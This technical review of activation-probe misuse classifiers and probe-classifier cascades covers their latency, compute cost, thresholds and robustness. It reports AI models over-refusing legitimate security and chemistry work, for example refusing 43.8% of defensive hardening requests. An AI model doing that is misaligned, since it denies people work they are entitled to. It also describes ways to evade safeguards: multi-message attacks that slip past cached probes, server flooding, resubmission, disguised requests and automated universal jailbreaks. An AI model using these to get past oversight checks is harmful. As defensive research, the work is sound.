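A running update makes each score available almost at once, but smoothing delays detection. Suppose the average is −4 when a harmful passage begins, each of its tokens scores +4, and the threshold is +2. With α = 0.1, the average after k harmful tokens is 4 − 8 × 0.9ᵏ. It passes +2 at the 14th token, when about ten words of the passage may already be on the screen. Setting α to 0.5 would cut this to three tokens, but a single odd token would then be much more likely to cause a false alarm.

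The server can deal with this lag by holding text back or withdrawing it. The following comparison is inferred from how streaming works, not measured. If the server always holds back the latest 14 tokens and the model takes 20 milliseconds per token, the user sees the first word 280 milliseconds late. The answer then appears at its normal speed. When it is complete, the server releases the last 14 tokens together, so the full answer arrives no later than it would without the holdback.

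Withdrawing text adds no delay, because the server shows the answer immediately and deletes it if the probe fires. By then, however, the user may have read or copied the harmful part, and a program connected to the model will have received it. Holding text in a buffer before showing it is therefore safer for something like a weapon recipe, where a few lines can matter. This only helps if the harmful text is still in the buffer when the probe fires and, if a second classifier has to confirm the flag, when that check finishes.

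An external classifier lags further behind the model's output than a probe does. The exchange classifier described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues examines the answer in batches of tokens, so the first token in a batch isn't checked until the last has been generated. Because the classifier keeps its own cache of the conversation, it processes only the new batch at each check and doesn't have to reprocess the prompt.

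### Which designs add delay?

The 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared methods for checking prompts and considered how each would affect the time to first token:

- Probes that use the average or moving average add no delay, according to the study, because they use activations from the normal prefill.
- The suffix probe, which reads the end of a question added to the prompt, can add delay because the guarded model has to process the extra tokens. The same tokens make it the most expensive of the study's probes.
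- The detector made by retraining the model's last layer can add delay for the same reason, since it uses a suffix too.
- A small external classifier need not add any. It can run alongside the main model and, being much smaller, should finish first.
- A two-stage system delays the small share of prompts that go to the second stage.

According to the study, probes should have a further advantage when checking answers. They can produce a score while the model is generating, whereas a separate classifier is always at least one pass behind.

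*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compares probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with separate guard models that check the prompt before the assistant starts. Peak GPU memory was 6.5 to 7.0 GB with the probes and 8.0 to 22.8 GB with a guard. Two of the three guards had 7 or 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the assistant they protected. A company that runs a small guard in parallel with a large assistant would save less time by switching to a probe.

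### Delays in milliseconds

The Gemini and Claude papers mostly give relative figures, such as a probe's computing as a share of a classifier's. The timings below come from open models.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses the closest match to a simple misuse probe, a linear probe on all layers that predicts whether a model needs a tool. The probe runs once, on the last token of the prompt. It added 0.35 to 0.69 milliseconds on six models, the largest of which was Llama 3.3 70B.

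Most of that time cannot be spent on arithmetic. The probe on the largest model reads 663,552 numbers, 11 times as many as the probe on the smallest, but it adds only 0.69 milliseconds of delay, compared with 0.38 for the smallest. Its 1.3 million operations should take a modern GPU a few microseconds at most. The rest of the delay probably comes from collecting the activations and starting the calculation.

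The study describes the overhead as less than 1%, but it also gives prefill times of 10 to 100 milliseconds, so the probe's 0.38 milliseconds could be nearly 4% of a fast prefill. That delay hardly matters once per prompt, but an output probe runs at every token. Yu and colleagues measured 4.5 milliseconds per token on a 4-billion-parameter model, and an extra 0.38 milliseconds per token would slow its answers by about 8%. To avoid most of that slowdown, an output probe needs to be built into the model's own sequence of operations.

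More elaborate probes can take longer. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) timed four probe designs for detecting invented facts in the output of Llama 2 7B. With the activations already saved, the simplest designs took about 1.6 milliseconds for a single answer, and one that runs a small transformer across the layers took 6.66. Generating the answer took over four seconds, so these times are negligible for a probe that runs once at the end. A 6.66-millisecond probe would be far too slow to run at every token.

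### Getting activations out of a fast server

A GPU can waste a lot of time waiting for instructions from the CPU. Fast servers avoid this by recording the model's sequence of GPU operations and replaying it for each token. They also merge neighbouring operations and reuse memory as soon as they can. These optimisations are designed for cases where nobody needs the model's intermediate values, but a probe has to read some of them.

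The simplest way to read activations is to interrupt the model at each layer and copy them to the computer's main memory. Yu and colleagues tested a plug-in that does this for vLLM, a widely used open-source server. Even at one request per second, the median time to first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds, and the time per token rose five- to eightfold. Each copy made the model wait and prevented the server from replaying its recorded operations.

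Their own system adds a small operation to the recorded sequence that copies each activation to a separate buffer on the GPU. A background process then transfers the buffer's contents to main memory while the model keeps running. Copying activations from every layer raised the time per token for Llama 3.1 8B from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. In live serving at moderate load, the overhead averaged about 6%. Copying a layer's main activations left the model's output bit-for-bit identical, but reading some values inside the attention calculation could change it slightly.

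The researchers were exporting activations for general use, which takes much more work than scoring them. When they collected data from all 325 possible points during prefill, the link between the GPU and main memory couldn't keep up, and the overhead exceeded 570%. Their system can then skip monitoring for some requests, which is reasonable for research. In a safeguard, those requests would go through unchecked, and an attacker could try to cause this by flooding the server.

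A misuse probe can avoid the problem by calculating its score on the GPU and exporting only the score. A linear probe's score is a sum, so the server can add each layer's part as the layer finishes and then discard that layer's activations, without assembling the activations from all layers. When a company splits a large model across several GPUs, each GPU can calculate its own part of the sum and pass on a single number.

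Ready-made tools are still designed mostly for other uses. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which presents an open-source plug-in, describes vLLM as lacking access to important internal states. vLLM's *extract hidden states* documents a built-in way to save activations, but it is meant for training other models and for offline analysis. vLLM's developers write that before this option existed, people who needed activations often had to switch off prefix caching and automatic batching. They also warn that saved activations can take up a lot of space. In their example, activations from four layers for an 8,000-token text, with 4,096 numbers per token and layer, take up about 260 MB at two bytes per number.

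### Many conversations at once

A server usually handles many conversations at once. With continuous batching, it combines tokens from many requests in each pass, and requests join and leave the batch as they start and finish. One request may be halfway through prefill while another is on the 300th token of its answer. The probe can score all of them together, but it has to keep a separate running total for each request and add each new score to the right total.

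Spanioli and David (2026) show in *GateWatch* that misuse probes can run inside vLLM. Their probes look for a few features in the activations and combine them with simple logical rules, such as "A or B, but not C". The probes run within the recorded sequence of operations, and the server stores each request's state under the slot vLLM assigned to it, so continuous batching and splitting long prompts work as usual.

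The researchers ran 1,000 probes at once on Gemma 2 9B, using a single A100 GPU. The server kept 97% to 98% of its normal throughput. At eight requests per second, the 99th-percentile time per token, which only the slowest 1% exceed, rose by 5.5%. With 1,000 ordinary linear probes, which also read every layer and token, the server kept 95% to 96%. Many of the probes were synthetic or had random weights, so these figures measure only speed. They suggest that a company could run separate linear probes for cyberattacks, chemical weapons and many other subjects with little slowdown.

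Larger probes added more delay and used more memory. Running a thousand small neural networks as probes raised the 99th-percentile time per token by 23.7%, and probes that first translate each activation into about 16,000 features raised it by 95.5%. When these two types read all layers and tokens, they also left only 68% to 72% of the usual space for the KV cache. With less cache, a server can handle fewer or shorter conversations at once, so a probe's memory use can matter more than the computation it adds.

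### Cached prompts

In a chat, each new message normally goes to the model together with everything before it. Prompt caching avoids processing the old text again by storing the keys and values from earlier requests and reusing them whenever a new prompt begins the same way. If a 57-token prompt shares its first 32 tokens with an earlier one, the model computes activations for only the last 25, and the probe can read only those.

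The probe would still get some information about the cached text, because the model uses the stored keys and values when it processes the new tokens. But it would lose the cached tokens' own scores. An attack spread over several messages could then score below the threshold at each step, even if the whole conversation would have exceeded it.

One solution is to cache the activations too. LMCache's *Hidden states* describes a store that saves activations under the same keys as the KV cache, so a server can retrieve both for the same text. The store accepts just the newly computed activations and adds them to those already saved. If a layer produces 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, storing its activations takes about 8 KB per token, or more than 7 GB for a 900,000-token prompt.

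Saving the probe's running state would take far less space. The sources on serving do not describe this for misuse probes, but it follows from the update formulas. At the end of each cached block of text, the server could store one number for a moving average or two per head for an attention probe. When a later request reuses the block, the probe would continue from those numbers. The server would need a saved state at every point where a new prompt can branch off from an old one, and it would have to discard every saved state when the company installs a new probe. It would then have to run prefill on the old text again before the new probe could score it.

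Reusing an old verdict instead of the running state would be simpler but less safe. A verdict records only which side of the threshold the text fell on, so a conversation that scored just below the threshold would look the same as one about cooking. The probe would then score the next message without the evidence from earlier ones.

### Storing activations for training

During training, by contrast, developers want to save activations so they can reuse them many times. Kramár and colleagues generated the activations once on Google's AI accelerators and saved them to disk. They then trained probes on small machines that could not have run Gemini and evaluated them on ordinary processors. This made it practical to try thousands of designs.

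The storage needed for activations depends mainly on how many layers are saved. For a hypothetical model with 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, saving one layer of a 20,000-token conversation takes about 160 MB. Saving every layer of a 62-layer model with 5,376 numbers per token in each layer would take about 13 GB for the same conversation, which helps explain why Anthropic recomputes its activations instead of storing them.

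At 8 KB per token, the data for the 812 harmless long prompts in the Gemini test would take up about 6 TB, even with only one layer. The researchers split that test across many ordinary processors, each loading its own share of the data. When training on long prompts, they loaded data from the different training sets in turn to keep the mix even. Optimising the data-loading software improved accelerator use about fivefold.

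## When does a larger classifier take over, and does the pair stop attackers?

A probe uses little enough compute to check every request, but it makes too many mistakes to decide every case alone. In a cascade, the probe screens all the traffic and a larger classifier examines only part of it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a cascade. The two cascades differ in which cases they pass to the larger classifier and in how they reach the final decision.

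### Two thresholds in the Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. Prompts that score in between go to a Gemini model instructed to look for cyber misuse, and that model's classification is final. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the cascade passes a prompt scoring 0.05, flags one scoring 0.95, and sends one scoring 0.6 to the larger model.

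The researchers' method for setting the thresholds starts with the larger model judging every prompt. It then hands prompts back to the probe from both ends of the score ranking, and the probe clears the lowest-scoring prompts and flags the highest-scoring ones. At each step, the method picks the end that adds the least error per call saved. If clearing the 1,000 lowest-scoring prompts would add one mistake and flagging the 1,000 highest would add five, the probe takes over the low end first. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right about prompts that the larger model gets wrong. The simplest alternative is to put the thresholds at equal distances from the score at which the probe alone would act, but this wastes calls to the larger model if the probe makes most of its mistakes on one side.

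A developer with a fixed computing budget could sometimes do slightly better by switching at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this by resubmitting a request until the random choice favored them. The policy with the lowest error does not need random switching.

Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had a weighted test error of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. Using the probe and sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, but sending more than the best share raised the error again. Pairing the probe with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive model, worked less well than pairing it with Flash at every cost, even with the cost of Pro's reasoning left out.

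The improvement over Flash is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap at most points on the curve. The researchers also drew the curve by trying different thresholds on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter, but the best point on such a curve tends to look better than it would on new data.

The paper also gives two deferral rates for the same lowest-error point, about 8% in the main results and about 3% in an appendix. Neither is a forecast for a live product, because the test data listed in the paper has roughly 20,000 attacks and 34,000 ordinary prompts, a far higher share of attacks than an assistant would normally receive.

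### A combined score in Anthropic's cascade

When the score from Anthropic's probe passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then combine the two classifiers' logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe's logit is +2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined logit is −0.25, which the sigmoid turns into a score of about 0.44. With a probe logit of +4, the combined logit would be 0.85 and the score about 0.70, even though the classifier still rates the exchange as harmless. In the Gemini cascade, by contrast, the probe's score no longer matters once a prompt reaches the larger model. But unlike Anthropic's probe, the Gemini probe can flag a prompt without a second check.

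Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low because escalating an exchange sends it to the larger classifier rather than refusing it. In the December 2025 shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, while the whole system flagged 0.05%. The larger classifier therefore checked about 110 exchanges for every one that the system would have refused.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues contrast their first stage with OpenAI's, a fast classifier that checks whether the text is about biology. A topic filter like this also has to escalate ordinary biology questions, so it probably sends more traffic to the second stage. But to evade it, an attacker would have to disguise the subject itself, not just make the request look legitimate.

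### What a cascade costs

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade as:

total cost = first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost

They use the escalation rate for harmless prompts because they assume harmful ones make up a negligible share of real traffic. In their 2025 tests, the second stage was a classifier as large as the guarded model. Putting a moving-average probe or a retrained last layer in front of it cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. When total compute was below 5% of the full classifier's, the probe was the best first stage.

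Before it added a probe, Anthropic built a cascade from two external classifiers. The first cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on everything costs 1 unit, this cascade costs:

0.333 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

The first stage accounts for about 77% of that. A probe costs almost nothing and escalates 5.5%, so the newer cascade costs:

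0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units

The ratio is 7.9, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction in the paper. Most of the reduction comes from making the first stage use almost no compute, which by itself would cut total compute from 0.43 to 0.10 units. The rest comes from the lower escalation rate.

The formula is accurate only if escalated exchanges are of average length. They are probably longer, because a long answer gives the probe more chances to cross the threshold. The larger classifier may therefore read more than 5.5% of the text. The match with the reported saving doesn't rule this out, since the researchers may have calculated that saving with the same formula.

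The paper's comparison table measures compute on a scale where the older system, with separate input and output classifiers, uses 100. The single exchange classifier uses 150, the cascade of two external classifiers 27.8, and the probe cascade 3.5. The cascade design explains only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8. According to the paper, the updated second-stage classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts.

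According to Anthropic's post on the system, it would add about 1% to computing if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, which takes less computing to run, so the percentage there would be larger. An offline test of a similar cascade suggested that it could be more robust than the Haiku classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computing. At the escalation rate seen in production, the system uses about one-eighteenth of the computing needed to run that classifier on everything.

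The Gemini cost claim is harder to reproduce. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. By the simple formula, deferring 8% of prompts would cost about one twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt, and deferring 3% about one thirty-third. The test set includes prompts of nearly a million tokens, so a fiftieth is possible if the deferred prompts are unusually short. The claim may also refer to another point on the curve, where the cascade defers fewer prompts and still has a lower error than Flash.

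### How a weaker classifier can improve a stronger one

In the 2025 study, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, even without averaging the two classifiers' scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this happens because the classifiers make different mistakes. In their design, the system flags a prompt only if both stages flag it, so the first stage can remove some of the second stage's false alarms.

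Suppose the stronger classifier, used alone, wrongly flags 500 of 100,000 harmless prompts and catches 90 of 100 harmful ones. A first stage passes on 10% of the harmless prompts and 98% of the harmful ones. If the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, the cascade raises only 50 false alarms and still catches about 88 harmful prompts. The developer can then lower the second threshold to catch more attacks, accepting some extra false alarms. If the same harmless prompts confuse both classifiers, the first stage may pass on all 500, leaving the number of false alarms unchanged.

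In the Gemini results, the selected probe and Flash made different mistakes. The probe missed 2.41% of attacks disguised with published jailbreak techniques, while Flash missed 8.74%. Flash did better on attacks hidden in stories, missing 20.65% compared with the probe's 42.46%. But it also flagged 14.09% of short, harmless security questions, about twice the probe's 6.71%. The cascade uses Flash only when the probe's score falls between the two thresholds, so Flash can't catch an attack that the probe scores very low.

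Averaging scores can help in another way, because unrelated errors partly cancel out. If two scores have errors of the same typical size s, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the average of the two scores has a typical error of:

s × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Averaging reduces the typical error by only about 3% when the correlation is 0.9, and by about 19% when it is 0.3.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked a set of jailbreak attempts. The Haiku classifier's ranking was more like that of another, smaller external classifier than like the probe's. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier blocked more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging the two external classifiers. The researchers chose the weights on the same test data they used to report the results, which could overstate the combination's performance. Equal weights did almost as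 well, so any overstatement is probably small.

Since the probe and the external classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, the difference between them probably comes from the probe's access to Claude's activations.

### Paid attacks on Anthropic's systems

Anthropic paid people to attack each version of its system, with a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000. They had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. Language models graded the answers by checking for important details. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer.

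| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe cascade, based on usage logs. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to develop and did not reach the required level of detail on all eight questions. Four attacks on the oldest system met that standard on every question, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier also met it on every question, after 100 hours.

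The probe cascade has the lowest rate in the table, but one vulnerability is too little data to show that it is the most robust. If its true rate were the same as that of the cascade of external classifiers, and each attempt had an independent chance of success, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The results are better evidence that Anthropic reduced the compute needed without making the system much easier to break.

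The tests also differed. For both cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with their grading criteria, and raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks. These changes should have helped the attackers, so they are unlikely to explain the lower rates. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that this matters little to their first comparison, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That argument is weaker for a probe, because a probe depends on the guarded model's activations.

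Paid participants can also miss attacks that specialists find. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on the cascade of external classifiers that drew detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme did, though it took substantial effort and automated tools. The paper does not report a comparable result from expert testers for the probe cascade. The researchers also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifiers worked.

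### Can an attacker just fool the probe?

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raised an objection to cascades in 2025. If an attacker can get the weaker first stage to treat a harmful prompt as safe, the stronger classifier never checks it. If the first-stage probe escalates 80% of a new type of attack, the cascade misses at least 20%, however good the second stage is.

A low escalation threshold makes the probe harder to evade. Throughout the answer, an attack on Anthropic's system has to keep its score below a threshold that 5.5% of ordinary exchanges exceed. A probe that refused requests by itself would need a much higher threshold, which would be easier for attackers to stay below.

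Disguising a request can also make the answer less useful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The researchers don't find this reassuring, because the large gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

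The paid attacks are the best evidence against the objection. Attackers found vulnerabilities at about the same rate in both systems: 0.0088 per thousand attempts for the cascade of external classifiers and 0.0089 for the single exchange classifier. If the cascade's first stage, which uses less compute, had been easy to get past, the rate should have risen sharply. The rate for the probe cascade was lower still. However, attackers found so few vulnerabilities that a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed.

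The published tests do not establish the stronger claim in Anthropic's post, that attackers find it much harder to manipulate Claude's internal representations than its final output. In the paper, the researchers tested the probe by itself only on jailbreaks collected earlier, and live attackers faced the probe and the Haiku classifier together.

Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques for Gemini "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. They automated such an attack by having a language model rewrite harmful requests, and told it whether earlier attempts had got past the monitor and drawn a harmful answer. This feedback did not help, as repeating the first step ten times worked better than ten rounds of revision. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacking model's instructions,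 the success rate of a single attempt rose from 20% to 26%.

Repeated attempts are dangerous even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If every request had a 26% chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. The true average would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise than others. Kramár and colleagues suggest that measures aimed at individual users could supplement their work.

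The two papers' conclusions about attackers conflict less than they seem to, because their tests were different. Anthropic's participants needed one strategy that worked on at least six detailed questions about CBRN weapons. A Gemini attack needed to work on only a single request about hacking, where harmful and legitimate questions are much more alike than they are for CBRN weapons.

### Independent tests

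Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute got past earlier versions of the company's classifiers with prompt injections. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded the harmful conversation, and Anthropic responded by changing the design of its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack.

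In February 2026, UK AISI announced a fully automated method for developing universal jailbreaks, which it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker needs to know only whether the system blocks each input. The institute says the defence had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human attacks, but the figure for the probe cascade is 1,736 hours, so the result may concern an earlier version without a probe. It still shows that a defence can withstand many hours of human testing and then fail against an automated attack.

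Computer Weekly reported that every system in the institute's broader testing was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. However, the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) later tested two of Anthropic's newer models, using four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three language models judged the apparent successes by majority vote. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising the text almost never succeeded, and most of the successful attacks adapted over repeated attempts.

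That study measured the whole product, so it cannot show how much a probe contributed. Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as one layer of protection alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Any layer that acts during a conversation, including the model's own refusal training, may have stopped a failed request.

The evidence on Fable 5's cyber safeguards has the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, researchers at the US centre tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's account of an outside assessment. The account also came after Amazon had bypassed the original safeguards by rewording a request, as Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reported. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of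 a jailbreak at its "critical" severity level and said it was still working to make the classifiers more robust.

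## How many false alarms are acceptable, and who bears them?

Suppose an assistant receives 100 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are malicious. A safeguard that flags 90% of the malicious requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce 900 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

Catching every malicious request would add only 100 true alarms, so a better detection rate would hardly help. For half the alarms to be true, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.0009%, or nine in every million harmless requests.

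Whether 111 false alarms for each true one is too many depends on what the two errors cost. The usual rule in decision theory is to flag a request when:

p / (1 − p) > cost of a wrongful refusal / cost of a miss

If answering a harmful request does 1,000 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one, the developer should refuse any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Most of the people refused will then have done nothing wrong. Refusing them is easier to defend when the requests are about nerve agents than when they are about a network scanner that any attacker can download.

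For a single user, the risk depends on how often they use the assistant. Anthropic's probe cascade had a flag rate of 0.05%. If flags fell evenly and independently, someone who sends 600 requests a month would have this chance of at least one flag:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Over a year, the chance would be about 97%. Someone who sends 30 requests a month would have a 1.5% chance in any month.

In practice, flags aren't spread evenly across users. Suppose 1% of requests concern the guarded subjects, and the probe flags 5% of those and no others. A specialist who sends 600 such requests a month can expect about 30 refusals, while users who never ask about these subjects get none.

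### Error weights in the Gemini study

To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave each kind of error a weight and looked for the threshold with the lowest weighted average:

weighted error = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one dataset and wᵢ is its weight. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. The researchers explain that real attacks are very rare, and that they accept an occasional false alarm on a hard negative but almost never want to flag an ordinary prompt.

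These weights apply to error rates, not to numbers of requests, so they favour users less than they appear to. With weights of 50 and 5, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in ordinary false alarms counts as much as a rise of one point in missed attacks. In the hypothetical traffic above, those rises amount to 100,000 more wrongful flags and 10 more missed attacks, so one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 wrongful flags.

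The low weight on hard negatives can be misleading for the same reason. If harmless security questions are one twenty-fifth as common as ordinary prompts, a weight of 2 for security questions and 50 for ordinary prompts counts every wrongly flagged request equally. If security questions are rarer than that, each wrongly flagged one counts for more than a wrongly flagged ordinary prompt.

However, the validation data used to choose the threshold appears to have contained only ordinary prompts and attacks, with no hard negatives. If so, the weight given to hard negatives affected the overall test score but not the threshold. The team measured the false alarm rate for security questions but did not control it.

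An earlier version of the work gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. The researchers raised the weight because the thresholds it produced missed too many attacks. The table shows the selected probe's results under both weights.

| Error | Weight of 5 on misses | Weight of 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.23% | 0.37% |
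| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Plain attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Attacks in stories missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |
| Published overall test error | 2.64% | 0.88% |

With the lower weight on misses, false alarms on ordinary short prompts and on security questions both fell by about 70%, while the share of plain attacks missed almost doubled. In the hypothetical traffic, this would prevent 490,000 false alarms a day and let through 81 more attacks, or about 6,000 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. That trade looks worthwhile if a missed attack is as bad as 2,000 false alarms, which is what a weight of 1 implies, but not if it is as bad as 10,000, which is what a weight of 5 implies.

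The daily numbers would probably be lower in a general assistant, because the ordinary test prompts were all about coding, which is closer to hacking than most conversation is.

The probe's overall error fell from 2.64% to 0.88%, but the two figures are weighted differently, so the fall doesn't mean the probe improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, has no threshold to adjust and made the same mistakes in both analyses, yet its overall error fell from 2.04% to 1.32%.

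The weights can also change which classifier scores best. Flash beat Gemini 2.5 Pro under the first weighting and lost to it under the second. With a weight of 1 on misses, the plain attention probe had an overall error of 0.94%, close to the selected probe's, even though it missed 92.21% of long attacks.

### Limits on false alarms

Anthropic sets a limit on false alarms and then looks for the best detection within it. In the 2025 study, Sharma and colleagues let their classifiers raise the false-alarm rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations. They allowed a rate of up to 5% on single-turn WildChat questions and an increase of up to 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a test made of harmless requests that sound harmful. For the 2026 comparisons, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues generally set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

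A limit on false alarms means the developer doesn't have to estimate how many attackers there are or how much harm a missed attack would do. The Gemini team also tried fixed cutoffs but found the results confusing, because a small change could abruptly push a classifier past the cutoff.

A limit on the false-alarm rate across general conversation protects the average user, but it doesn't control who gets flagged. A classifier could meet the 0.1% limit even if every conversation it wrongly flagged came from a chemist.

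### Anthropic's published refusal rates

Anthropic's two papers give five figures for production traffic:

| System | Published rate | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers, January 2025 | 0.38 points above the unguarded model | 3,800 |
| Input and output classifiers, 2026 paper | 0.073% | 730 |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 0.036% | 360 |
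| Cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 500 |

The final system refuses about 32% more requests than the single exchange classifier and 39% more than the cascade of external classifiers. At 100 million requests a day, the difference between the cascade's 0.036% and the final system's 0.050% would be 14,000 extra refusals a day. Adding the probe meant the safeguard needed much less compute, but did not produce the lowest refusal rate. This is easy to miss because the paper compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025.

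The 2025 figure measures only the increase over the unguarded model, so it leaves out requests that Claude would have refused anyway. The later rates may include some of those requests. The older system also guarded only against chemical weapons, while the newer ones cover all CBRN weapons.

The two figures may also use different units. The 2025 figure comes from a sample of conversations, but the 2026 paper defines its flag rate as a share of queries. At 0.05% per query, a conversation with five independent queries would have about a 0.25% chance of a flag. If the 2025 test counted each conversation once, part of the apparent improvement comes from the change of unit.

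A flag rate is also not a false positive rate, because it includes correct flags. With a flag rate f, a share p of requests that are malicious, and a share d of those that the system catches:

false positive rate = (f − p · d) / (1 − p)

Suppose the probe flags 0.05% of all requests and catches 90% of malicious ones. If one request in 100,000 is malicious, the false positive rate is about 0.049%, almost the same as the flag rate. If 40 in 100,000 are malicious, the false positive rate falls to about 0.014%. The published flag rate of 0.050% is consistent with both.

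### Why false alarms concentrate on certain professions

A misuse classifier judges text, so it can flag experts, who use much of the same vocabulary as the people it is meant to stop. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws, which could come from the owner testing the code or an intruder starting a break-in. Students' questions can also resemble misuse, and the hard negatives in the Gemini study include questions from people learning on security training platforms.

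The burden of false alarms can be very uneven. In the Gemini results, with the weights the team chose, a harmless security question was almost ten times as likely as an ordinary coding prompt to cause a false alarm.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran their 2025 classifiers on 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The researchers selected the conversations by subject and didn't screen out harmful ones, so a few of these blocks may have been correct.

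The classifiers raised more false alarms on advanced questions. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in the much harder GPQA. A chemist doing advanced research would therefore be wrongly flagged more often than a first-year student. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' limited ability to interpret technical material. Among equally robust classifiers, larger ones generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions.

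Anthropic's later probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, although all of them had the same 0.1% limit on WildChat. Scientists therefore bore more of the false alarms. In the final system, the Haiku classifier can correct some of these mistakes.

*A Content-Based Framework* suggests including legitimate demand in the decision. It rates a request on two kinds of potential harm, its value for defence, how often legitimate users make it, and its technical complexity. In the decision rule above, a request that thousands of defenders make every day has a low p, even if it sounds alarming. A developer could use the same properties to decide which harmless examples to prioritise when training a probe.

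### Refusals in security work

The following studies measured refusals by whole products or models, so the rates show what users encounter but not how much a probe adds.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts, all from defenders in a competition where student teams protect computer networks against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These figures include vague answers that avoided practical detail.

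Refusals were most common for some of the most important work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

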